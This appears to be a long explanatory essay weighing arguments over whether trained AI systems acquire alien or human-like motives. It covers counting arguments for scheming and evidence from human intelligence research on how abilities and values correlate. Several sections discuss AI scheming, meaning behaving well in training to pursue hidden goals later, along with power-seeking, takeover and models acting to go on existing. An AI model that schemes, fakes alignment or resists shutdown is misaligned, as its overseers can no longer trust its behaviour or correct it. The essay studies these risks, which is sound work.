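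Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how arbitrary the resulting motives can be with a story about intelligent birds who evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. Thirteen stones seem correct to them and nine seem wrong, much as some jokes seem funny to us. One bird guesses that love and friendship might evolve in quite a few species, because they seem less accidental than humour or correct nests. She is less hopeful about machines, because the process that makes them is so unlike evolution.

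Carlsmith finds one difference between training and evolution encouraging. Evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. A language model learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human text before developers start rewarding it for being either, so training can build its motives out of those concepts. He accepts that a machine can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks early understanding makes caring more likely.

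He also complains that pessimists cite Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a sign that AI is hard to control, but don't treat the many well-behaved models as a sign that it is easier than they feared. The complaint is partly fair, but a machine with strange motives would also behave well most of the time, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than a clear case of a model pursuing something no human would want. Carlsmith has yet to see an especially worrying case of that kind. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly been trying to finish a task, to be helpful or to go on existing, all of which people can understand. Even so, he thinks their motives would probably look quite alien if we could see them properly.

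Strange goals aren't necessarily dangerous. A machine that loved a particular shade of blue might be happy with one painted wall. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if a machine has a great many preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so that more matter and energy always help to satisfy it. Suppose that each of *n* preferences has an independent 5% chance of being open-ended:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

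That is 64% for 20 preferences and 92% for 50. Carlsmith sees two gaps in this argument. A machine may not have dozens of separate preferences, and an open-ended preference may not determine what the machine does. He lists three other things that affect whether a machine tries to seize power: how content it would be without power, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failing. Ambition alone is enough only if taking over is easy and can be done in many ways. That may be true of a superintelligence with no rivals, but is less likely for the systems that come before it.

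### Minds that grow up among people

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, thinks the pessimists pay too much attention to what is merely possible. In his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) points out that the laws of physics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about this because it is so unlikely. He would rather know which goals very intelligent minds will probably have, given how people will actually make them.

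He answers that people will build these minds, teach them and work with them, and that the minds will then change through experience from that starting point. He grants that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might well not care about humans, but says nobody is going to pick one that way. He also agrees that a machine free to rewrite itself will probably drift away from its original goals. But he rejects the conclusion that this would probably end the human race, because he thinks nobody knows enough to say so.

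He is right that the starting point matters, but living among people doesn't guarantee caring about them. Dogs and rats have both adapted to living around humans, but only dogs seem to like us. And if nobody knows enough to call disaster likely, we can't call it unlikely either.

When Goertzel wrote this, the idea that machines would absorb human culture was mostly a hope. By January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, companies were training their best models on enormous amounts of human writing. Amodei writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from this text, in the form of personas. A persona is a consistent character, with its own traits and motives, that a model can enact. He uses this to argue against the picture of a machine that pursues only one narrow goal.

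He still thinks such machines could be dangerous, but he expects the danger to come from recognisably human failings. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in the science fiction it was trained on, reason from ordinary moral ideas to a monstrous conclusion, or settle into a persona that enjoys power.

Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. A superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would treat people just as badly as one that wanted paperclips, and writers use a single goal only because it is easier to explain. It helps to work through a case with two. Suppose a machine has enough metal for a million objects, and that *p* paperclips and *s* staples are worth

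$$p + 100 \ln(1 + s)$$

to it. The first staple is worth about 69 paperclips, so the machine really does want staples. But each further staple is worth less than the one before, and after 99 of them it does better to make a paperclip. It ends up with 99 staples and 999,901 paperclips. Having a second goal has barely changed what it does, and neither goal gives it any reason to leave metal for anyone else.

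The reply works for goals that are all about filling the world with something, but many human motives aren't like that. Thorstad's sense of fairness stops him from robbing a bank, rather than competing with his wish for money over how to spend the proceeds. Whether Amodei has an answer to Yudkowsky depends on whether models inherit motives of that sort from human writing or only a longer list of things to want.

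### Motives that apply to actions

Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Amodei's company when he wrote his essay, thinks this sort of restraint matters more than whether a machine's motives are human. He accepts that if a superintelligence pursued a long-term goal hard enough, even a slight error in the goal would almost always be disastrous. But he wants machines that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, not machines that run the future according to their own goals, however good, because even a machine with perfect human values might decide to take over to promote them.

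The difference shows up when telling one lie now would prevent five later. A machine trying to minimize the total number of lies would tell it, while a machine that rejects any action involving lying would refuse. Carlsmith wants machines to treat resisting shutdown or seizing power the way the second machine treats lying. They could still work towards long-term results when asked, as long as they considered only permissible means.

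Such a machine might have very strange reasons for refusing. Carlsmith compares it to image-recognition programs. Small changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person can make these programs misidentify it, which suggests that they process images differently from people, yet they are reliable enough to be useful. Similarly, the machine only has to refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

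There may also be a market for machines like this. Grace notes that employers would often rather hire someone who predictably follows the rules than someone who advances the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. But a machine that won't break the law will sometimes earn less than one that will, and Carlsmith recognises that companies will want machines that pursue results over months or years.

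Carlsmith takes very seriously the possibility that a machine will find a way around its own rules. If there are 1,000 ways for it to take control and 990 of them involve lying, a machine that never lies still has ten left, and the better it is at planning, the more likely it is to find them. Human virtues would have the same weakness, but it would be harder to predict how alien motives would apply in a new situation. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on machines with alien drives to turn down power when they are smarter than us. He hopes to do so only briefly, with systems that can help make the next ones safer. His argument shows that safe machines needn't think like people, but not that training will produce the refusals he wants.

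### Counting the possible goals

Many people reach a pessimistic conclusion through a shorter argument, known as the counting argument. They reason that most possible goals would be bad for humans, so a machine's goal will probably be bad too.

The version that Belrose and Pope attack comes from Carlsmith's earlier report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. A sincerely helpful AI needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal would give it a reason to behave well until training ends. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce one.

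Counting the ways an AI's mind could turn out can give different probabilities, depending on what counts as one way. Suppose that only four goals are possible, and that an AI with any of them would pass all its tests. One person might give each goal an equal chance. Another might give equal chances to the AI being sincere and to it pretending, then divide the chance of pretending among the goals that involve it.

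| The AI's real goal | Equal chances for each goal | Equal chances for sincere and pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people (sincere) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Paperclips (pretending) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Staples (pretending) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Digits of pi (pretending) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| **Chance that it is pretending** | **3/4** | **1/2** |

Both people are considering the same cases with the same information. If they expand the list of bad goals to 1,000, the first person's answer rises to 99.9% while the second's stays at 50%. Someone else could just as easily divide "helping people" into 1,000 varieties and conclude that the AI is almost certainly sincere.

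Both people use the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal chances when we know of no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope reject the principle. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice so that each side comes up equally often, and that nobody has made gradient descent choose equally often among goals.

They also show that the same reasoning fails badly elsewhere. A network that learns to add two four-digit numbers has to deal with 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 of these problems. The number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right is

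$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

and nearly all of them get nearly all the other sums wrong. A counting argument would therefore predict that the network won't learn to add, but it does. This isn't because bad networks are impossible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and found that these networks often lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

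Defenders of the counting argument reply that the count should give more weight to simple rules, because more networks implement them. Suppose a network's settings are a string of 100 bits. A rule that fixes 10 of the bits leaves 90 free, so 2^90 strings produce it. A rule that fixes 60 leaves 40 free, so only 2^40 strings produce it. A string picked at random is then 2^50, or about a million billion, times more likely to produce the simpler rule. This explains why networks learn to add, which is much simpler than a long list of unrelated answers.

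The defenders then say that human-friendly goals are complicated, so training should still favour simpler, worse ones. But how complicated a goal is depends on what the network already contains, as Taylor's point about reusing parts of a mind suggests. Describing helpfulness might take thousands of bits from scratch, but only a few in a network that has already learned the concept from human writing. A weighted count is more sensible than a plain one, but nobody can do it without knowing what training favours, which is the point in dispute.

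A commenter cites an experiment that shows how much the details of training matter. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead. When they moved the coin in just a few per cent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin, as they intended, even though many odd rules would also have fitted all the games it had played.

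More varied examples would not expose a schemer so easily. If *S* means that the AI is scheming and *H* that it is sincerely helpful, then

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{passes})}{P(H \mid \text{passes})} = \frac{P(S)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(\text{passes} \mid S)}{P(\text{passes} \mid H)}$$

We can test whether a network has learned to add by giving it new sums, because a network that has only memorised sums will fail on them. This is how we know that training favours real addition over memorising. It is harder to check whether training favours real helpfulness over pretending, because a perfect schemer passes every test, so passing is no evidence that a model is really helpful.

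Belrose and Pope also reply that an AI may have no real goal hidden behind its behaviour. A frog snaps at flies, but it would do just as well by snapping at small black dots, and they think there is no fact about which of these it is "really" aiming at. Similarly, they argue, a machine that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters. This works as long as the possible aims all lead to the same behaviour. But a superintelligence would create situations that nobody trained it for, and the difference between those aims could then matter a great deal.

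They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections to counting arguments don't support a figure that low, because a bad argument for scheming doesn't make scheming improbable. They also argue, among other things, that scheming takes long chains of reasoning, which networks are poorly suited to. That was more convincing before developers trained models to reason at length in writing.

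### Observations that would separate these views

These disagreements are about what training does, so experiments could help to settle them.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Going far beyond human knowledge makes a machine ruthless (Byrnes) | A model that learns from its own results, without new human text, treats people worse the more it discovers | It keeps founding new fields and stays considerate when cruelty would pay |
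| Training produces strange goals (Yudkowsky and Soares) | More capable models, free to do as they like, pursue things that no human wants and nobody rewarded | People who hear about a system's aims can't guess whether it is a human or a machine |
| Human culture gives machines human-like motives (Goertzel, Amodei) | Equally capable systems that learned from little human material have much stranger motives | Human-like motives fade as developers add more reinforcement learning |
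| Machines can reliably refuse to seek power (Carlsmith) | Better planners still respect the purpose of a rule when its wording leaves a gap | Better planners find and use more of the gaps |
| Bad goals are likely because there are so many of them | The same training, repeated from different random starting points, gives very different goals | It gives much the same goal every time |

The last result would defeat the counting argument, but training might still produce the same bad goal every time. In most of these experiments, a machine that knew people were watching could also behave as they hoped.

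Goertzel suggested studying this in systems too weak to do harm. Researchers could look for machines that cooperate while they are weak and turn on people when they get the chance, and test whether the way people treat them makes a difference. Failing to find such a machine would be less informative than finding one, since a weak system may behave well only because it can't yet plan a convincing deception.

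## Whether human abilities come as a package

People who expect a superintelligence to be well-rounded are often thinking of clever humans. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how strongly human abilities correlate.

### The general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be above average at imagining how a shape would look when rotated. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, write that hundreds of studies have found the same pattern and call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

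In the biggest survey of the older evidence, *Human cognitive abilities*, the psychologist John Carroll (1993) reanalysed more than 460 data sets and sorted abilities into three levels, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities such as memory in the middle, and one general ability at the top. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of his data with newer methods and concluded that he had probably found too many abilities at the middle level, and that most of them added little to what the general one already explained.

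Most of this research took place in Western countries, so Western schooling might have produced the pattern. To check, Warne and Burningham gathered 97 samples, totaling 52,340 people, for *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). A single factor emerged clearly in 71 of the samples. In 23 of the other 26, the analysis first produced several factors, but these correlated with one another and yielded a single higher-level factor. Some of the data came from researchers who doubted that the general factor was real or important, so the result is hard to attribute to a biased choice of tests.

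A general factor is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose that many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and that each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) If we rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, there are 3 units of variance to explain. Now add up each person's three scores. The variance of the total is the three separate variances plus twice the correlation for each of the three pairs:

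$$\text{Var}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = 3 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 6$$

To compare this with the original 3 units, we have to divide the total score by √3, which keeps the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That divides the variance by 3 and leaves 2. One combined score therefore holds 2 of the 3 units, or two thirds of the variance, and no other way of weighting the tests would hold more. For *n* tests that all have the same correlation *r*, the share is

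$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

The figure of two thirds is high partly because there are only three tests. Three unrelated tests would give one third, and ten tests with correlations of 0.5 would give only 55%. A stricter method counts only what the tests have in common. If a hidden general factor had a correlation of 0.71 with each test, it would produce correlations of 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5 between them and account for half of the variance in each.

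Real correlations vary widely. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes an analysis of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who took seven tests. The first factor accounted for 36% to 53% of the variance, depending on the group of children, which by the formula above implies average correlations of roughly 0.26 to 0.45. Correlations were much higher in one of Warne and Burningham's samples, ranging from 0.72 to 0.89, but people in that sample took only four tests, three of them written tests of language. Across all their samples, the first factor accounted for an average of 46% of the variance, similar to the figure in the West.

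### Why it need not be a single ability

The general factor may not be a general mental power that some people have more of. Psychologists have suggested several things it could be, including the speed of mental operations and the condition of the brain's wiring. Kovacs and Conway call the wiring a promising candidate, but say it explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor.

The statistics can't show that a single general ability exists. Whenever all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, a general factor follows mathematically, so finding one adds no information beyond the positive correlations, which still have to be explained.

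In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues offer an explanation for why human abilities tend to go together. Suppose that lakes with clean water also tend to have more fish and a wider variety of plants. A statistician could extract a "general lake factor" from the measurements, but a biologist wouldn't look for a single substance that makes lakes good, because clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. The same may be true of a growing mind. For example, a better memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn help the child use their memory more effectively.

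In their model, called mutualism, each ability grows until it reaches a level set by its own resources and by help from the others:

$$x_i = K_i + M \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the final level of ability *i*, *K*ᵢ is the limit set by that ability's own resources, such as the size of a brain area, and *M* is the strength of the help. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and compared three cases.

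| Simulated people | Correlations between resources | Help between abilities (*M*) | Correlations between abilities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0 | 0 | about 0 | none |
| A common cause | 0.5 | 0 | about 0.5 | one |
| Mutual help | 0 | 0.05 | about 0.5 | one |

Someone who had only the test scores couldn't tell the last two groups apart. To see how such weak help can have such a large effect, we can solve the equation for 16 abilities with *M* = 0.05:

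$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2 \sum_{j} K_j}{1.05}$$

Each ability depends on its own resources plus a fifth of the total resources for all 16 abilities. Because all of a person's abilities depend partly on the same total, the correlation between any two of them is 0.51. The total serves as a general score, but one person's may be high because of an excellent memory and another's because of a gift for language, so two people with the same score needn't have anything particular in common.

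The model can also produce Carroll's levels. When van der Maas and colleagues made the help stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between groups (0.02), they got four broad factors with a general one above them. As the help between groups weakens further, the groups become more independent and the general factor eventually disappears.

Mutualism predicts that abilities become more closely linked as children develop. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, tested this on 17,979 American children between kindergarten and fifth grade. The general factor's links to the tests stayed about the same, while most abilities in particular subjects became more distinct. This pattern fits better with the idea that children invest a general ability in whatever they study and enjoy. It doesn't rule out mutualism, since much of the mutual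 strengthening could have happened before the children started school.

Kovacs and Conway offer a different explanation, called process overlap theory. Any one test uses several mental processes, and different tests share some of them. Suppose two tests each depend equally on ten unrelated processes and share five of them. Their scores will have a correlation of 5/10 = 0.5, even if no single process is used in every test. Kovacs and Conway think the shared processes are mostly those of attention and control, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions.

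Some of the evidence comes from memory tests, in which people's scores for words and for positions in space are only loosely related when they simply repeat a list. The scores become much more closely related if people also have to do another task between the items, such as reading sentences aloud. This extra task needs attention whether people are remembering words or positions. Kovacs and Conway point out that damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial abilities while sparing verbal ones, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. That shouldn't happen if people used one general ability for both. Defenders of a general ability can reply that such injuries affect only the specific abilities beneath it. Kovacs and Conway accept this as a possible answer but find it hard to reconcile with the brain evidence as a whole.

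Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores from their theory without including a general ability, and a model with a general factor still fitted the results. So at least two mechanisms could produce the pattern seen in human test scores without a general ability. Nobody has shown which of them is right, or ruled out a single cause.

### Less of a package at the top

The most able people are presumably the most relevant to predictions about superintelligence, and their abilities seem less closely linked than other people's. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies spanning 100 years and found that the average correlation between tests falls as ability rises. Among the Irish children, the first factor accounted for 43.6% of the variance in those who did badly at verbal reasoning and 36.2% in those who did well, which corresponds to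 a drop in the average correlation from about 0.34 to 0.26.

*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a review of 51 studies with 264,300 participants, mostly supports the finding. So does *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), which analyzes the widely used Wechsler tests. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) saw a difference in the same direction among British twins aged 7 to 10, but it was mostly too small to be statistically significant.

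Process overlap theory offers a natural explanation for this pattern. Someone with poor attention will make mistakes on every test, however good their vocabulary is. Once attention is good enough, scores depend more on particular talents. But Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that something as ordinary as illness or low motivation could also create the pattern. A child with a fever does badly on every test, so the lowest group's scores all fall together.

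The drop is modest, and the correlations remain positive. It does not support the idea that abilities become more strongly correlated as intelligence increases, but extending the trend to minds far beyond the human range would be rash.

Averages over large groups also hide how uneven individuals can be. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 gifted American children since the early 1970s (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). The children took the SAT, a university entrance test, by the age of 13. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) looks at those who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in either maths or verbal reasoning. Some of the children with exceptional maths scores had even more impressive verbal scores, while others only just reached the top 1% in verbal reasoning.

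These differences were related to the work people did decades later. In a group of 563 children from the top 1%, those who went on to publish in the humanities or social sciences had tended to do better on verbal than spatial tests, while those who obtained patents had shown the opposite pattern. Those who published scientific research had tended to be strong in maths, verbal reasoning and spatial ability. Together, the three scores at 13 accounted for 18% of the variance in the kind of creative work people had produced by 48, which is a lot over 35 years but leaves most of it unexplained.

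We should expect uneven profiles like these even if a general factor exists. Suppose maths and verbal scores have a correlation of 0.5. A child who is 1 in 10,000 at maths is about 3.7 standard deviations above average, so the best guess for their verbal score is half that, or about 1.9. That is in the top 3%, which is excellent but much less extraordinary. Whether we call such a child well-rounded depends on whether we compare their verbal ability with their own maths ability or with other people's verbal ability.

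Lubinski and Benbow warn that tests can hide differences between abilities when they are too easy. If these children had taken the same tests at 17 or 18, the age the tests were designed for, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum on everything and looked equally gifted in every area.

### Training one skill

Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average. Perhaps chess and music improve the mind in general, or perhaps intelligent children are more likely to take them up and persevere. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments that gave people chess lessons, music lessons or memory training, and then tested their other abilities. The training had small to moderate benefits overall, but the benefits tended to be smaller in better-designed experiments. This suggests that most of the apparent effect came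 from weaknesses in the studies.

Researchers still dispute whether music training improves other abilities. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of later data from Sala and Gobet, argues that the pair treated closely related skills inconsistently across comparisons. It finds an overall benefit of 0.234 standard deviations, which would move a child from the 50th to about the 59th percentile.

This limited transfer is compatible with mutualism, the view that abilities help one another to grow. In the simulated people, increasing the resources for one ability by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19, a sixth as much. At that ratio, a course that improved someone's memory by 0.6 standard deviations would eventually improve each of their other abilities by 0.1, and most experiments are too small and too short to detect that. So the lack of transfer is good evidence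 that nobody becomes brilliant at everything by practising one thing, but weak evidence about why abilities are linked.

Savant syndrome is the most extreme case of narrow ability in humans. Savants have a developmental disorder or an intellectual disability along with an extraordinary talent in a specific area. Kim Peek, an inspiration for the film *Rain Man*, was one of the best known. According to Osmosis' *Savant Syndrome*, he could work out calendar dates hundreds of years into the past or future but relied on his father for everyday care.

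Cases like Peek's show that a human brain can combine a brilliant skill with serious difficulties elsewhere. But such cases are very rare, and the skills are of only a few kinds. PsychiatryOnline's *Tonight I saw a miracle* reports that the psychiatrist Darold Treffert lists music, art, mechanical ability, very fast arithmetic and calendar calculation. None of these requires making long-term plans or dealing with people who want to stop you, so a machine with talents of this sort could be astonishing without being dangerous.

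### Artistic hobbies among great scientists

There is also some evidence that the highest achievers are unusually broad. The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein and his colleagues compared the hobbies of different groups of scientists. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *Top scientists are more artistic* (2015), they found that the average scientist is no more likely than anyone else to have an artistic or craft hobby. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences are 1.7 times as likely as the average scientist to have one, members of Britain's Royal Society 1.9 times, and Nobel laureates 2.85 times.

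The groups' hobbies were recorded in different ways, which could by itself produce the apparent steady rise with achievement. According to Inside Science, the figures for ordinary scientists came from a 1936 survey and those for the American public from a 1982 survey, while the figures for laureates came from biographies and obituaries. Suppose that 40% of both laureates and ordinary scientists have an artistic hobby. If biographers mention nine out of ten such hobbies and a survey picks up only one in three, the recorded rates will be 36% and 13%. Laureates will then seem 2.7 times as likely to have an artistic hobby, even though the true rates are equal.

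Even a real difference would have several possible explanations. Successful scientists may come from richer families that pay for piano lessons, or may have more freedom to arrange their time. Someone who plays the violin also doesn't necessarily play it well. If anything, the study is better evidence about motives than about abilities, because people pursue hobbies for their own sake. It suggests that a person can achieve great things in science while also caring about other things.

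### One species

All these studies compare people with other people. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a meteor kills everyone but one person. The survivor could still reason and remember, but there would no longer be a general factor, because there would be nobody to differ from. The general factor therefore can't be a necessary part of every intelligent mind.

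Abilities that go together in humans can be completely separate in machines, at least in simple ones. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any of them and has no vocabulary. The link between these abilities in humans therefore doesn't come from the tasks themselves.

Testing more people adds little evidence about other possible minds, because humans all share a brain plan and a long childhood among other people, which makes them closer to a single case than to many independent ones. Anything that affects the whole brain, such as a gene, an illness or a poor diet, will tend to raise or lower many of their abilities at once. Researchers have also found general factors in other mammals, but those mammals share much of the same brain plan.

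One of the explanations might also apply to machines. If human abilities go together because they help one another develop, a machine should also become broad, provided that learning in one area makes it better at learning in others. If they go together because attention limits them all, a machine without that limit could be much more uneven than any person. Developers could test whether learning carries over by training a system further in one subject and measuring how much its other abilities improve. Sala and Gobet collected experiments of this kind on people learning chess and music.

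## Whether more intelligent people have better values

Human abilities tend to be correlated with each other, and good values might be correlated with them too. If more intelligent people were reliably kinder, we would have some reason to expect the same of more intelligent machines. Psychologists have looked for links between intelligence and how well people reason about moral problems, whether they cooperate, and how much they care about others. These traits don't always occur together. A skilled fraudster, for example, might reason well about ethics and cooperate as long as it benefited them, without caring about anyone.

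Most of this research measures intelligence with IQ tests or similar tests. These cover reasoning and knowledge more thoroughly than planning, so a high score doesn't guarantee intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Reasoning about moral problems

The Defining Issues Test is a common measure of moral reasoning. In its original version, people read six dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. For each dilemma, they rate 12 considerations and rank the most important ones. People get high scores for favouring general principles over self-interest or existing rules. The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in stages, with principled reasoning as the highest.

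*Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning* (Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2019) combined 18 results covering 6,992 people and found that those with more academic ability did somewhat better on the test, with an effect size of 0.24 (0 would mean no link).

Some of this may just be verbal ability. In one study, gifted students outscored college freshmen four or five years older, and the researchers concluded that the test was "simply another way of measuring verbal ability". The test's defenders reply that verbal ability can't fully account for its scores. Corcoran and colleagues also mention studies in which neither verbal ability nor skill at abstract puzzles predicted the scores.

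Even if the test measures moral reasoning, its scoring reflects a particular view of good reasoning, so someone who thinks loyalty or tradition matters as much as abstract principle will get a lower score. It also doesn't measure how strongly people feel about the principles they choose. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes research in which more intelligent people held all the moral values studied less strongly. This may be because analytic thinking dampens the quick emotional reactions behind many moral convictions. So people can be good at identifying moral principles without being especially attached to them.

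### Kindness and callousness

The largest body of evidence on intelligence and caring comes from personality questionnaires. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combined more than a thousand studies that measured both personality and mental ability. Agreeableness, the general tendency to get along with others, had a correlation of −0.01 with general mental ability in 329,621 people. Agreeableness includes compassion and politeness, and compassion at first looks like an important exception.

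| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | Without the largest study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Politeness | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Openness to ideas and experience | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.13 |

*Of Anchors & Sails*, the book that presents these results, treats a correlation of 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. If the correlation of 0.26 between intelligence and compassion is right, someone more intelligent than about 98% of people would, on average, be more compassionate than about 70%.

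But Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960, supplied 354,547 of the 357,568 people behind that figure. Stanek and Ones repeated the calculation without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, and the correlation disappeared. Project Talent was large and representative, so it would be wrong to ignore it. The other 16 samples contain only 3,021 people, but that is enough to make it unlikely that the typical correlation in studies of that kind is as high as 0.26. Compassion also had a slightly negative correlation (−0.07) with fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, across 42 samples. The link between intelligence and compassion therefore seems to depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how.

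Single studies can give quite different answers, which is a reason to rely on the combined results. For example, Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a correlation of −0.24 between agreeableness and general ability among 299 Spanish students. However, the combined results all depend on people describing themselves, and clever people may be better at recognising which answers make them look kind.

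Intelligence may protect people slightly from extreme callousness, even if it makes little difference to ordinary kindness. A preprint of *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined 105 correlations from 27,094 people. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.07 with psychopathy, a pattern of traits that includes manipulating people, feeling little remorse and acting on impulse. Its correlation was −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder and −0.11 with conduct disorder, a diagnosis given to children and teenagers who persistently break rules and harm others.

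The overall figure for psychopathy combines two small effects in opposite directions. More intelligent people scored slightly higher (0.14) on the interpersonal part, which covers superficial charm and manipulation, and slightly lower (−0.16) on the emotional part, which covers coldness and lack of remorse. Only a handful of studies measured the parts separately, so these two figures are less certain.

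*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism and found no meaningful link between intelligence and any of them, except that the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy was associated with slightly lower intelligence. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, reports that Michels's correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. In its own sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking found larger negative correlations between intelligence and both narcissism (−0.20) and sadism (−0.24), but no notable correlation for Machiavellianism.

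Some of the negative correlations may arise because researchers often study psychopathy in prisons, and intelligent psychopaths are more likely to stay out of prison. But even if the correlation of −0.07 is exactly right, it leaves many very intelligent people who don't care about others. If both traits follow a bell curve, and "highly psychopathic" means more than two standard deviations above average on psychopathy, then about 2.2% of people of average intelligence are highly psychopathic, compared with about 1.6% of people two standard deviations above average in intelligence.

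### Cooperating because it pays

Studies of cooperation are more encouraging. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) measured people's intelligence and, two days later, had them play games for points. They separated the more intelligent people from the less intelligent, and people played only within their own group. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

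| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 points each | 12 for you, 50 for your partner |
| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for your partner | 25 points each |

Defecting earns a player more in any single round, whatever the partner does. But after each round the game either continued or ended at random, so a player who defected might face a less friendly partner in the next round. In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. Among groups formed to differ in agreeableness, higher agreeableness raised cooperation only temporarily.

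A completely selfish player who plans ahead would cooperate too. Suppose that your partner will cooperate until you defect and will then defect for the rest of the game. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Your expected total is

$$\text{if you always cooperate: } \frac{48}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{if you defect: } 50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

If δ is 3/4, cooperating earns 192 points and defecting earns 125. Cooperating is better whenever δ is above 0.08. So a player who cares only about points will cooperate with a partner who can retaliate, unless the game is almost certain to end. If the partner can't retaliate, the same player would defect in every round and earn 50 points each time instead of 48.

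Proto and colleagues suggest that less intelligent players often lose sight of their longer-term plan, which is called "goal neglect". In a simple test for this, people see pairs of letters and numbers and have to read out any letter that appears on the right. When a minus sign appears, they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores are more likely to carry on as before, even though they can repeat the rule correctly. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma might intend to cooperate but take the extra two points for defecting. Intelligence had a strong effect on cooperation in games that traded a gain now against a loss later, as we would expect if planning were the cause.

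A game with only one round is a better test of kindness, because nobody has to worry about the partner's revenge. Suppose you value each of your partner's points at *w* times one of your own and expect your partner to cooperate. You should then cooperate if

$$48 + 48w > 50 + 12w, \quad\text{that is, if } w > \tfrac{1}{18}$$

Caring about the other person even 6% as much as yourself is enough, while a purely selfish player defects.

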